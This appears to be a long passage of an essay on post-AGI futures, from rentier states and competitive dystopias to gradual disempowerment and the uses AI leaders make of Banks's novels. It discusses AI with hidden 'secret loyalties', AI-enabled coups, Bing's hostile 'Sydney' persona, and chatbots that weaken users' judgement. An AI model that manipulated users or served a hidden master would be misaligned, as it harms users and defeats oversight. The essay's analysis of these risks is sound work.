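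Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to replace the government, and they used oil money to win over the population. Across the world, secondary school enrolment after 15 years was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that faced such a movement than in those that didn't. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because better public services don't satisfy people who want their own country.

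Omanis got clinics and schools because a revolt might have succeeded. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and armed drones to remove that threat in an automated state. Eibl and Hertog note that welfare programmes tend to last, partly because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. But a ruler with nothing to fear from opponents could cut them anyway.

Oil states provide no test of the last steps of the argument, because every rentier state on record still depended on some of its people. Even a king who collects no taxes needs soldiers who will fight for him and officials who will work.

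### Why Norway is different

Norway is the usual example of an oil state that treats its people well. Its national fund held more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. According to VoxEU's *Norway's wealth*, the law made oil and gas common property before any oil was produced, and the state has since taken about 80% of the profits above normal returns. The central bank manages the fund, which keeps politicians at some distance from the money.

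Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, emphasise that Norway was a stable democracy with an efficient civil service and a strong labour movement before oil production began in 1973. This gave many groups a say in politics, so no small group could take the oil money for itself. Most voters also had more to gain from public services than from tax cuts. Norway has expensive petrol and good hospitals, whereas many less democratic oil states neglect health care and use cheap petrol to please influential groups.

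The share of Norwegian adults in the labour force also rose, from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006, as more women took jobs and the state provided more childcare. Oil brings in only about 30% of government revenue. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can share a windfall while it still needs its people, but an automated economy would be a much harder test. *Avoiding the resource curse?*, a history of the country's resource policy, says Norway still relies so heavily on oil and gas that it is hard to say whether it has escaped the resource curse.

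### What might restrain the owners

Voters could follow Norway's example and secure a share of the machines while they still have leverage. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Strong institutions might likewise survive automation if people prepared them in time. But wages could rise for much of the transition, as they do in some economic models, so voters might see little need for a share when they were best placed to demand one.

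A share also needs protection after people receive it. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 Alaskans elected a new governor who had promised to restore the full payment. Constitutional protection would make a share harder to cancel, but courts can't enforce a constitution against a ruler whose robots aren't bound by court orders.

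Abundance might make leverage less important, because looking after everyone would cost the owners little. In the earlier illustration, replacing everyone's original wages took less than 4% of output after 20 years of rapid growth. An owner who cared even slightly about strangers could spare that much. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would cushion people, but reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit. They also worry that a country would fall behind its rivals if it taxed its AI companies to support its people. However, a tax of 4% of output would be a small handicap.

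Equatorial Guinea suggests that people in power may not provide for everyone else even when it would cost them little. Vaccines and clean water would have taken only a small part of the country's oil income, but the president's circle kept the money. O'Brien's Party would be worse because it wants people to suffer, so lowering the cost of helping them would not make it kinder. Even a generous owner could change their mind or leave the machines to a less generous heir. The residents of Brain's American dormitories are fed and housed at little expense, but they can't leave.

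Competition between owners could stop any one of them from taking over. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's machines were used in a coup, another's might help to stop it. They also recommend that AI developers check their systems for secret loyalties, which are hidden instructions to serve a particular person or group. Drago and Laine expect several powers to have advanced AI, and think a single winner would be extremely dangerous because nobody could correct that winner's mistakes.

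Rivalry would put less pressure on owners to share than it put on past rulers. Kings and parliaments competing for power often had to offer people something because they needed recruits and taxpayers. Owners with automated armies would compete for chips, energy and land instead. Orwell's three powers have been rivals for decades, and each treats its own people as badly as the others do. People could try to move to a kinder country, but Drago and Laine expect fewer countries to admit them, because the main economic reason for accepting immigrants is the work they do.

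Drago and Laine would therefore rather keep people useful. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and later to give everyone an AI that serves them personally. People would then keep their leverage for as long as a person with an AI did better work than an AI alone. But by Drago and Laine's own account of how firms behave, employers would drop the person once that stopped being true.

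## Dystopias in which nobody is in control

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Manna*, the people in charge could make everyone else's lives better but choose not to. A society can also go wrong when nobody has that choice. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a deliberately absurd example in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), building on a remark by Bostrom about dystopias without dictators. A country has two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule or speaks against it. All the citizens, including the leaders, hate the shocks, and they could stop tomorrow if they all agreed to. But each expects the others to enforce the rules, so each keeps obeying and enforcing them.

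### Competition that leaves people out

Alexander uses the name Moloch, borrowed from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for situations in which competition rewards people for giving up something they value. In one of his examples, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, rats that give up art to search for food leave more offspring than the artists, and after some generations no rat makes art. The surviving rats are no better fed than before they gave up art, because the population has grown to the most the island can support.

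Human societies have mostly avoided this fate, and Alexander gives four reasons. First, people have sometimes had more resources than they could use up. Second, bodies have limits, so even a slave owner gets less work from slaves who never sleep. Third, firms need customers and workers. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let its coffee become too bad or its wages too low, because Americans would stop buying and Ethiopians would stop picking. Fourth, people can make agreements and enforce them. Alexander expects technology to gradually remove the surplus, the bodily limits and the need for workers. If a robot could pick the coffee, for example, the plantation's owner would no longer need to please the pickers. He doubts that agreements will be strong enough to make up for these losses.

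How much harm this does depends on what the losers lose. Suppose two groups of automated firms start out the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a little on parks and concerts for its human neighbours and grows by 9%. The first group's size relative to the second is then

after 100 years: (1.10 ÷ 1.09)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5

after 500 years: (1.10 ÷ 1.09)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 96

The generous group's share of the total falls from half to 29% after one century and to 1% after five. But the group itself grows more than 5,000-fold in the first century, so its neighbours have far more parks than they started with. The neighbours are in danger only if both groups need the same land or energy, or if the larger group can take what it wants.

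*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes between losing everything to a competitor and keeping your property while your share of the world shrinks. Bostrom considers even a shrinking share a disaster, because faster-growing competitors would use up space and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive might not mind a shrinking share.

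Bostrom's paper also contains an early version of his best-known image of this kind of future. He imagines "uploads", software copies of human minds. An upload could pay one specialist program to do its arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words, and another to run its personal life. More efficient uploads would outcompete those that insisted on doing these things themselves. Eventually the economy might consist entirely of specialised programs trading with one another, none of them conscious. It would be richer and more intricate than ours, with "nobody there to benefit from it". Bostrom later called it "a Disneyland with no children". Raemon (2022) uses the passage containing that phrase as an epigraph in *Takeoff & Takeover*, a collection of essays about AI.

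Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing humans, since conscious machines could have good lives. His dystopia, in which nobody conscious is left to enjoy what the economy produces, depends on consciousness being useless for production. Banks assumed the same about the Culture's factories, but the Culture still has conscious citizens to enjoy the goods. In a milder scenario, Bostrom imagines workers who stay conscious but do only repetitive work, because humour, love and sport no longer help anyone to compete. He doesn't predict either outcome, and argues only that past progress gives us little reason to trust that unguided competition will keep producing things we value.

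Alexander's later post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers include a mother who drives her child to soccer practice. An algorithm then replaces the inventor, robots the workers, and software the chief executive, and each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Output grows quickly, even though no person wants what these companies produce.

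Alexander shows how companies in such an economy could be each other's customers, without people. A steel company could buy only mining robots and sell only steel, while a robot company bought only steel and sold only mining robots, and the two could expand indefinitely. Alexander doubts that anyone would set this up on purpose. The first companies sold things to people, later ones sold things to those companies, and tracing the shares back far enough should always lead to a human owner. The loop would have to form by accident, or through small errors that added up across a hundred layers of companies. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks superintelligence will probably arrive before anyone has built a whole economy around AI.

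The economist Robin Hanson describes a competitive world in far more detail and with much less horror in *The Age of Em* (2016). An em is a software emulation of a particular person's brain. Copying one is quick and cheap, so somebody makes another copy whenever an em can earn more than it costs to run. Wages therefore fall until they barely cover that cost. Employers want the best workers, so most ems are copies of a few extremely productive people, and many exist only long enough to finish one task.

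Hanson mainly wants to predict this world, and he doesn't regard it as simply bad. Ems would work most of the time for subsistence pay, but software can subsist comfortably, without hunger or illness and in beautiful virtual surroundings. Hanson expects that there would be a great many ems and that most would find their lives worth living. He adds that our distant ancestors would have disliked much about how we live. Alexander thinks Hanson should call this world a nightmare, because ems that could edit their own minds would have to give up art, love and eventually consciousness to stay competitive. They disagree partly about engineering. Hanson assumes that nobody in this world understands brains well enough yet to redesign them, so his ems still fall in love and tell jokes.

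Biological humans do surprisingly well in Hanson's book. In a passage quoted in a critical review on Econlib, an economics website, Hanson expects them to live far from the ems, and most of them to have "a comfortable retirement" paid for by investments in the em economy. The reviewer calls this a "bizarre definition" of being marginalised. But humans who own nothing would have no such retirement, and the rest would depend on ems continuing to respect their property. Hanson argues that ems would rely on the same laws to protect their own savings, so robbing humans would be risky for ems.

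Bostrom gives three reasons for not relying on property rights. Powerful competitors could steal property or get governments to pass laws in their own favour. The owners' or their heirs' values might change so that they no longer cared about the things worth protecting. Even if everyone wanted worthwhile lives to continue into the distant future, each person might leave the expense to others.

He therefore proposes taxing mindless production and subsidising the kinds of mind and activity that we value. A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, so he thinks the policy would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. That could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a dictatorship. A singleton would have no competitor to restrain it, and if it chose the wrong values it could lock them in.

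The blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests a gentler remedy, a little altruism. It argues that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that many of his traps disappear if they are only 95% selfish. This is plausible where a small sacrifice is enough, as when fish farmers share a lake and each could buy a filter to keep it clean. Altruism works less well over centuries if generous groups grow more slowly. In the illustration above, giving up one percentage point of growth reduced a group to 1% of the total.

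### Gradual loss of influence

People might also lose control without a new kind of mind or an economy of steel and robots. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI kept improving steadily, no system rebelled and nobody seized power. They think people influence large institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but also without trying, because institutions that depend on people's work have to keep those people alive and reasonably cooperative. They think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate methods, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

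In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output and most income is wages, so people are both the main buyers and the main suppliers. If AI did most of the work and made most buying and investment decisions, firms would have less reason to make what people want. At first people might still grow richer while a rising share of output went into computing that served no human purpose. Later, AI-run firms might outbid people for land and energy. Entertainment could stay cheap while food and housing became unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Critch and Russell's "production web", in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it is faster. This would result from companies making sensible business decisions, unlike the accident that Alexander described.

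Culture, meaning beliefs, habits and art, has always depended on people to pass it on. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. AI systems that write, recommend and increasingly read could spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

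People might make more and better art than ever while losing influence over everything else. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have used modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, but remain marginal in the states they live in.

Governments, too, would need citizens less as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Drago and Laine worry that a small elite would benefit, but in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario politicians lose control as well. Ministers start asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Elections continue and ministers still sign the documents, but the law becomes too complicated for them to judge what they are signing.

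Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let one institution correct another, as when states regulate markets or public opinion restrains states, can also spread damage between them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence governments and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. Attempts to fix one institution can also shift the problem to another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains power over them just as it stops needing them. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct control of the state would limit that power, but it would also make it easier for anyone who could sway voters to capture the state.

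Sahoo (2026) adds in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that governments focus on visible emergencies. A ministry might repeatedly rescue collapsing industries without ever addressing the cause of the collapses, which is the slow decline in people's economic role.

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues disagree about where the argument goes wrong. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the point that culture has so far had to keep people alive and productive, but argues that the convincing versions of the scenario depend either on badly aligned AI or on power passing to a few humans. If everyone had a faithful AI adviser, it could invest their savings as skilfully as any rival and warn them early enough to act if they were losing influence.

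This is a strong objection to the idea that people would lose everything without noticing. It is weaker where competition is the cause, because an adviser can warn a country that an arms race is dangerous but can't stop the other countries. The objection also depends on whom each AI serves. A ministry's AI might faithfully serve the ministry and leave the minister with nothing to do but sign documents. An AI that obeyed the minister personally would give one person far more power than ministers have now. Good investment advice may not preserve influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

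Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. Its feedback loops all make things worse, and society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect as well as what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to make them powerless might organise, strike or fight long before it could. The result might be a ban, a compromise or a war, but probably not a smooth decline.

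Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that firms and states under competitive pressure would work against it and that automated surveillance could stop protests early. However, such surveillance comes late in their scenario, and Jedlička's point is about what people do before then. His objection makes an unopposed decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win.

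*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that institutions now serve people well enough to correct themselves. If people have already become worse at telling what is true, they may not be able to recognise the problem or agree on a response. That would make the danger more serious and the proposed remedies less useful. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* complained that the scenarios needed more concrete detail.

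A follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, describes how clever people avoid the argument. A researcher will accept that AI could make workers unnecessary, but when the conversation turns to states or culture, will return to economics and ask whether machines could replace masseurs. People may well do this, but pointing it out doesn't answer a critic who has considered the economy, states and culture together and thinks they could keep one another healthy.

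Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They describe limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

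Acting early is one way to reduce the difficulty. *Position* (2026), a position paper on "token taxes", recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. It supports this by claiming that most people in oil states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. The fall in Omani child deaths shows that this claim is false, but the advice about timing doesn't depend on it. However, a tax that pays for people's incomes also makes them more dependent on the state, which is the shifted burden that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

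### Comfortable dependence

In Forster's *The Machine Stops*, Vashti lives alone in a small underground room with buttons for food, music, a hot bath and a bed. She lectures on music to an audience she never meets, and she dislikes daylight and being touched. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, wants her to visit him in person because he says the image on his screen is only something like her. He has secretly trained his weak muscles and climbed to the surface, but the Machine's repair apparatus has dragged him back.

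The people in the story become helpless in stages. The authorities kill babies who seem likely to grow up strong, since strong people would be unhappy in the rooms. Later they abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone objects. Engineers specialise so narrowly that "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the music starts to crackle and the beds fail to appear, people complain to a committee and then get used to it. Finally the committee admits that the repair apparatus needs repairing. The Machine stops soon afterwards, and the people underground die, while some exiles on the surface survive.

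Forster's society collapses, but the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) works. The World State breeds people in bottles, in grades suited to different work, from clever Alphas to Epsilons who can't read or write. Recorded voices teach them in their sleep to be glad of their own grade, and a drug called soma relieves any remaining sadness. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, says that "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". Mond is a ruler, but he gave up a career in physics to become one, and the citizens would probably keep the system if he resigned.

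The World State in Huxley's novel has chosen not to automate its economy. Its Controllers think work keeps people happy, so they set longer hours than production requires. Mond says that the state's offices are full of plans for saving labour, and that the lower grades could easily work only three or four hours a day. An earlier government tried a four-hour day in Ireland, which led to unrest and a sharp rise in soma use. Two years before the novel appeared, Keynes had suggested that three hours would be enough to keep most people content.

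The Epsilons in *Brave New World* are a problem for Drago and Laine's proposal to protect people by keeping them useful. The Epsilons are useful and could cause real trouble by striking, but this leverage doesn't protect them, because they can't imagine wanting anything different and so never think to strike.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI and culture. People can tell when they have lost their wages or their vote. But culture shapes what they want, so if AI changed the culture, they would experience it as a change in their own tastes. Elections and boycotts would not help, because nobody would feel that anything was wrong. Every upbringing shapes what people want, though, so a change in tastes doesn't show that anyone has lost anything. One test is whether people would keep their tastes if they knew where those tastes came from and had tried the alternatives.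 Huxley's citizens can't apply this test, because the Controllers lock away the old books and send dissenters to islands. Citizens of Banks's Culture may be the Minds' pets, but they can read anything in the public systems and they can leave.

Some evidence suggests that people like AI conversations that may weaken their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a user might be forming false beliefs or acting against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk. Users gave these ratings during the conversations, so the ratings don't measure how they felt a month later, but they do suggest that training a chatbot only to please users would increase the risk.

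Dependence alone is often harmless. Most city dwellers couldn't grow their own food or repair a power station, but other people can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, Vashti's society may not have been permanently disempowered while it still had respirators and engineers who understood the whole Machine.

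Property rights wouldn't help Vashti, who already has everything she asks for. An AI that acted in her interests might help more if it told her things she didn't want to hear, such as that the repair apparatus was failing or that she hadn't seen her son in years. But if she could choose her own AI, she might replace it with a more agreeable one. If she couldn't, the AI would be overruling her for her own good, and she would have to trust whoever had decided what that was.

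A society could also agree to keep its skills in use, as airlines do when they have pilots practise flying by hand. Some people would have to spend years learning to run farms, power stations and hospitals without AI, and each generation that never needed those skills would be tempted to cut the training to save money. Practice would also have limits, since the people in Forster's story could have survived on the surface if they had kept their respirators and their muscles, but they still would not have known how to mend the Machine.

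## How AI company leaders and their critics use these futures

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ended an essay about AI's benefits by discussing a novel by Banks, and named a section of an essay about AI's dangers after a novel by Vonnegut. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have each called Banks's Culture the best picture they know of a future with advanced AI. The three men draw different conclusions about how fast to build advanced AI.

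### Amodei's two essays

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described the world that powerful AI could produce if everything went right. He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026, or much later, and asked what would happen in the five to ten years after that.

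He forecasts that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in those five to ten years. Most cancer would disappear, doctors could cure most mental illness, and people might live to about 150. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, which come roughly once a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often years after they first became possible, so he thinks a huge supply of expert minds could make them at least ten times as fast. He doubts that these minds could make them a hundred times as fast, because cells would still take days to grow and patients would take months to respond.

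Amodei is less confident about the economy and politics. He presents his "dream scenario" for poor countries, growth of 20% a year, as a goal. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace. He expects AI will eventually be so cheap and capable that most people can't earn a living by working, and suspects a basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" ends with *The Player of Games*, in which Gurgeh beats the emperor of Azad at the empire's own game. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a contest designed by ruthless people. He thinks something similar happens in real history, because fairness and cooperation build on themselves. For example, he suggests that someone who accepts that a child shouldn't die of a preventable disease can easily be persuaded that other people's children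 shouldn't either.

Gurgeh's victory is Banks's invention, so it can illustrate the claim about history but can't support it. Amodei's chapter on politics also counts against the claim, because he writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely" and will take great sacrifice. Scott Alexander's rats, which give up art to survive, are an example of competition destroying good things, and a group with more convincing values can likewise lose to one that spends its time on weapons.

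Amodei also calls the Culture's principles "not unlike" his own, but he wants the rule of law, and the Culture has no laws. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy and thinks governments shouldn't hand their economic policy to one, while in the Culture the Minds do most of the planning. He and Banks agree more about how people would live, with health, freedom and plenty, than about who should run things.

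Amodei's second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is much darker and surveys the dangers on the way to that world. It appeared on 26 January 2026, and according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote it to jar people and provoke a public debate. In the section on the economy, titled "Player piano", he repeats his 2025 warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and suggests that the economy might meanwhile grow by 10% to 20% a year. American companies have so far attributed far fewer layoffs than that to AI, but the five years run until 2030.

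Amodei doesn't expect workers displaced by AI to recover as farm workers once did. When threshing machines and tractors took over farm work, people moved to factory jobs, which the machines couldn't do. He argues that an AI that can do most mental work could also learn the new jobs. He adds that AI has been improving from a mediocre programmer to a very strong one, and he fears that the same progress in other jobs will leave the least able people in an "underclass" with no work or very low pay.

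Amodei is just as worried about the concentration of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American output in the Gilded Age, and the same share today would be about $600 billion. Musk had around $700 billion when Amodei was writing, and Fortune (2026) put his wealth at more than $1.1 trillion in June, after SpaceX sold shares to the public. Like Drago and Laine, Amodei fears that democracy may stop working if people lose their economic leverage.

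In his 2024 essay he objected to AI leaders who sound like prophets leading their people to salvation, and to a science-fiction tone that brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. In a footnote to his 2026 essay he added that prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom are both unhelpful, for much the same reasons. He doesn't always follow his own advice, since the 2026 essay closes by considering only two extreme outcomes, asking whether humanity will build the beautiful society described in the 2024 essay or "succumb to slavery and destruction".

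### Musk and Hassabis on the Culture

In June 2018 Musk described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain ...". On 30 November 2025, in a podcast with the investor Nikhil Kamath that The Singju Post transcribed, he said that Banks's Culture books were the best imagining of the future he had read, that work would be optional in less than 20 years, and that money would eventually disappear. Musk thinks of money as a database for allocating labour. A trillion dollars is useless on a desert island because there is nobody to hire, and he expects money to be just as useless once robots do everything.

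But money also decides who gets things that robots can't make more of, such as the house on a particular beach. Kamath asked what people would compete for if everybody had enough, and Musk replied that he wasn't exactly sure. Musk also expected energy to become "the de facto currency". If people have to spend energy to get things, and some have more of it than others, then energy is a form of money.

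By July 2026, Elon Musk was giving a date, telling The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that money wouldn't matter in 2036 (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). He expected AI to exceed all human intelligence combined in about five years, and thought humans were unlikely to be in control in ten. When Beddoes reminded him that he had once said people would be pet Labradors at best, he answered that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures". He thinks an AI that is curious and seeks the truth will probably look after humanity. Like Banks's argument about curious AIs, this takes for granted that somebody will have made the AI that way.

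Musk presents all this as prediction. He told Kamath that it would happen "with or without me", and in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* he says people don't realise that it "will come to pass". This is close to the prophetic style that Amodei dislikes. It also understates Musk's own part, because he makes robots, rockets and AI models and can help bring about what he predicts.

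Hassabis has said less about the Culture, and his remarks are more modest. Boucher and McAvan quote him calling it "the best picture of a post-AGI future", citing interviews from 2018 and 2023. In 2020 he said the series showed how the universe might look after humanity had built AI and was living alongside it. He does not say in these remarks how quickly anyone should try to reach such a future. His admiration for the Culture has not kept him from supporting oversight. Beddoes mentioned that in July 2026 Hassabis had proposed a regulator, part public and part private, for the most advanced AI.

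### Abundance as a reason not to stop

Musk signed an open letter in 2023 that asked for a slowdown in AI. Three years later he told Beddoes that he probably wouldn't press a button to stop AI even if one existed, because he thinks the most likely result is plenty for everyone. She reminded him that in 2025 he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. According to the summary above the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he stands by that figure, but in the transcript he says only that the risk is "not zero", and when she asks again he talks about the eventual death of the universe.

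Whether to press the button depends on how good the good outcome is, how bad the bad one is, and what waiting would change, as well as on which outcome is most likely. A flight with an 85% chance of landing safely will most likely land safely, but nobody would board it for a holiday, because a crash is so much worse than missing the trip.

Suppose that a year of life in the age of abundance is worth two years of life now, that building AI today carries a 15% risk of immediate extinction, and that ten years of safety work would cut the risk to 5%. Someone with 40 years left to live can expect, in today's years:

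building now: 0.85 × 40 × 2 = 68

waiting ten years: 10 + 0.95 × 30 × 2 = 67

For that person it is nearly a tie. Over the next thousand years of human life, though, waiting is clearly better:

building now: 0.85 × 1,000 × 2 = 1,700

waiting ten years: 10 + 0.95 × 990 × 2 = 1,891

The numbers are invented, but they show that Musk's argument works only if either the people who count are mostly those alive now, who have less time to wait, or waiting wouldn't make AI much safer. If the risk stayed at 15% however long people waited, they would gain nothing from a delay and lose ten good years. Musk doesn't argue for either assumption.

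He relies more on a different claim, that nobody could stop AI even if they wanted to. If that is true, there is no decision for the abundance to justify. His own history makes the claim doubtful. He told Beddoes that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic then split off from OpenAI, and that this unintentionally sped AI up. If his decisions can make AI arrive sooner, other decisions could presumably make it arrive later. He still wants some precautions, with the leading companies talking every week or two and giving competitors a week or two to test each new model before its release.

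### The same prize as a reason for caution

Amodei imagines a future almost as bright as Musk's but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He says he concentrates on the risks because they are the only obstacle to a fundamentally good future. He argues that market forces will deliver many of the benefits whatever he does, but people's choices can greatly change the risks, so working on the risks achieves more.

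This seems right about inventing drugs, which companies have strong reasons to do, but it is less convincing about who gets them. Amodei himself says that bringing the benefits to poor countries will take a huge effort, and that people will have to fight for democracy. Someone persuaded by his picture of the future might reasonably work on those problems instead of on safety.

The argument also requires that careful companies not fall behind careless ones. A company that takes an extra year to test its models protects nobody if a rival releases an untested one in the meantime. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", since other companies would continue, and authoritarian countries would do so even if every democracy stopped. He proposes denying those countries advanced chips for a few years, so that democracies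 can use their lead to work on safety.

That plan depends on companies in democracies using their lead to develop AI more carefully, although each could gain by racing the others. Amodei wants common legal rules to prevent such a race, but admits that American policymakers have rejected most of what Anthropic has asked for. He blames the money, writing that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. His first essay may have made this worse, because a reader who believes that AI will soon cure cancer has good reason both to be careful with it and to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI would eventually prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths.

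### Warnings and yardsticks

A warning can be useful even if it probably won't come true, just as people fit smoke alarms in houses that will probably never burn. But the danger has to work in reality roughly as it does in the story, and the precautions have to deal with its cause.

Amodei's use of Orwell does well on both counts. Some people hope that several countries with equally powerful AI would keep each other in check. He replies that the world could then split into rival autocracies, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each strong enough to repress its own people. Governments would only need machines that can watch and outfight their citizens, not telescreens or Thought Police. His proposals address that cause by outlawing mass surveillance of a country's own citizens and making sure that a handful of people can never operate a drone army alone.

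*Player Piano* is a worse fit. Vonnegut's displaced workers are well provided for, but they are miserable because nobody needs them. Amodei's remedies are mainly about money and time. He wants better data on job losses, more philanthropy, progressive taxes, and companies to use AI to do more rather than to cut staff. If all of this worked perfectly, the result might look much like Vonnegut's town. Amodei is fairly hopeful about purpose, and thinks people can find it in projects they love once society stops tying their worth to their economic value. Vonnegut argues in the novel that this is harder than it sounds, and Amodei doesn't answer that argument.

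He also thinks stories could be dangerous in a more direct way. AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, including many stories in which AIs rebel, and he suggests, as one possibility among several, that these stories could lead a model to expect itself to rebel.

People also judge plans by comparing them to imagined societies. The comparison is misleading unless it covers whatever makes the society good. Musk expects machines to be in charge by 2036, much as the Minds run nearly everything in the Culture. In the novels, that arrangement is tolerable because the Minds are kind and people can leave. A country that gave its machines the same power without meeting either condition would resemble the Culture more than we do now, but it might be a much worse place to live.

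The investor Vinod Khosla was more cautious. He replied to Musk that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). In a 2024 essay, he had warned that AI could let a small elite thrive while everyone else faced economic instability. The Culture has both machines that can make enough for everybody and a system that distributes what they make, and Khosla's concern is with the second.

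### What the critics object to

In *The billionaire who did away with money*, the political economists Bellofiore and Vertova (2026) argue that Musk confuses the ability to produce something with the right to have it. The world already knows how to produce enough food for everyone, yet people still starve. When Beddoes asked Musk whether he would sell his robots or keep them to produce goods himself, he said it would be vanity to think that he would control an AI far cleverer than he is. Bellofiore and Vertova object that this answer is about 2036, while the question was also about who owns the robot factories before then.

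Bellofiore and Vertova also note that Musk told Beddoes that what his fortune really gives him, after taxes, is control over the direction of his companies for a while. They think this undermines his forecast, because wealth that gives control of factories, satellites and AI models still matters even if groceries are free. They seem to be right, since abundance would make money less important for buying dinner but not for deciding what the robots build. Fortune reports that Musk replied "Yeah, pretty much" when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him whether money was losing its value just as he became a multi-trillionaire.

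Other critics say that Musk has misread Banks. Tobias Carroll, in Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025), calls him a "bad fan", a term from the critic Emily Nussbaum. Musk has named SpaceX vessels after the Culture's ships, but Carroll doubts that he has learned the right lessons from the books. Banks had strong political convictions and destroyed his passport in 2003 to protest the invasion of Iraq. Bellofiore and Vertova say that Musk adopts the Culture's Minds and abundance but leaves out the end of private property and wage labour.

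The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* defends Musk and Jeff Bezos, who both admire Banks's Culture novels, against a critic, though it quotes Banks saying that he pretty much despised American libertarianism. Musk could consistently want a society like the Culture without sharing Banks's politics, and believe that private companies are the quickest way to create it. But in Banks's sketch of how the Culture began, the settlers have to break away from the states and companies that ruled them. Someone who thinks a company will deliver the Culture therefore disagrees with the part of Banks's account that he argued for most carefully.

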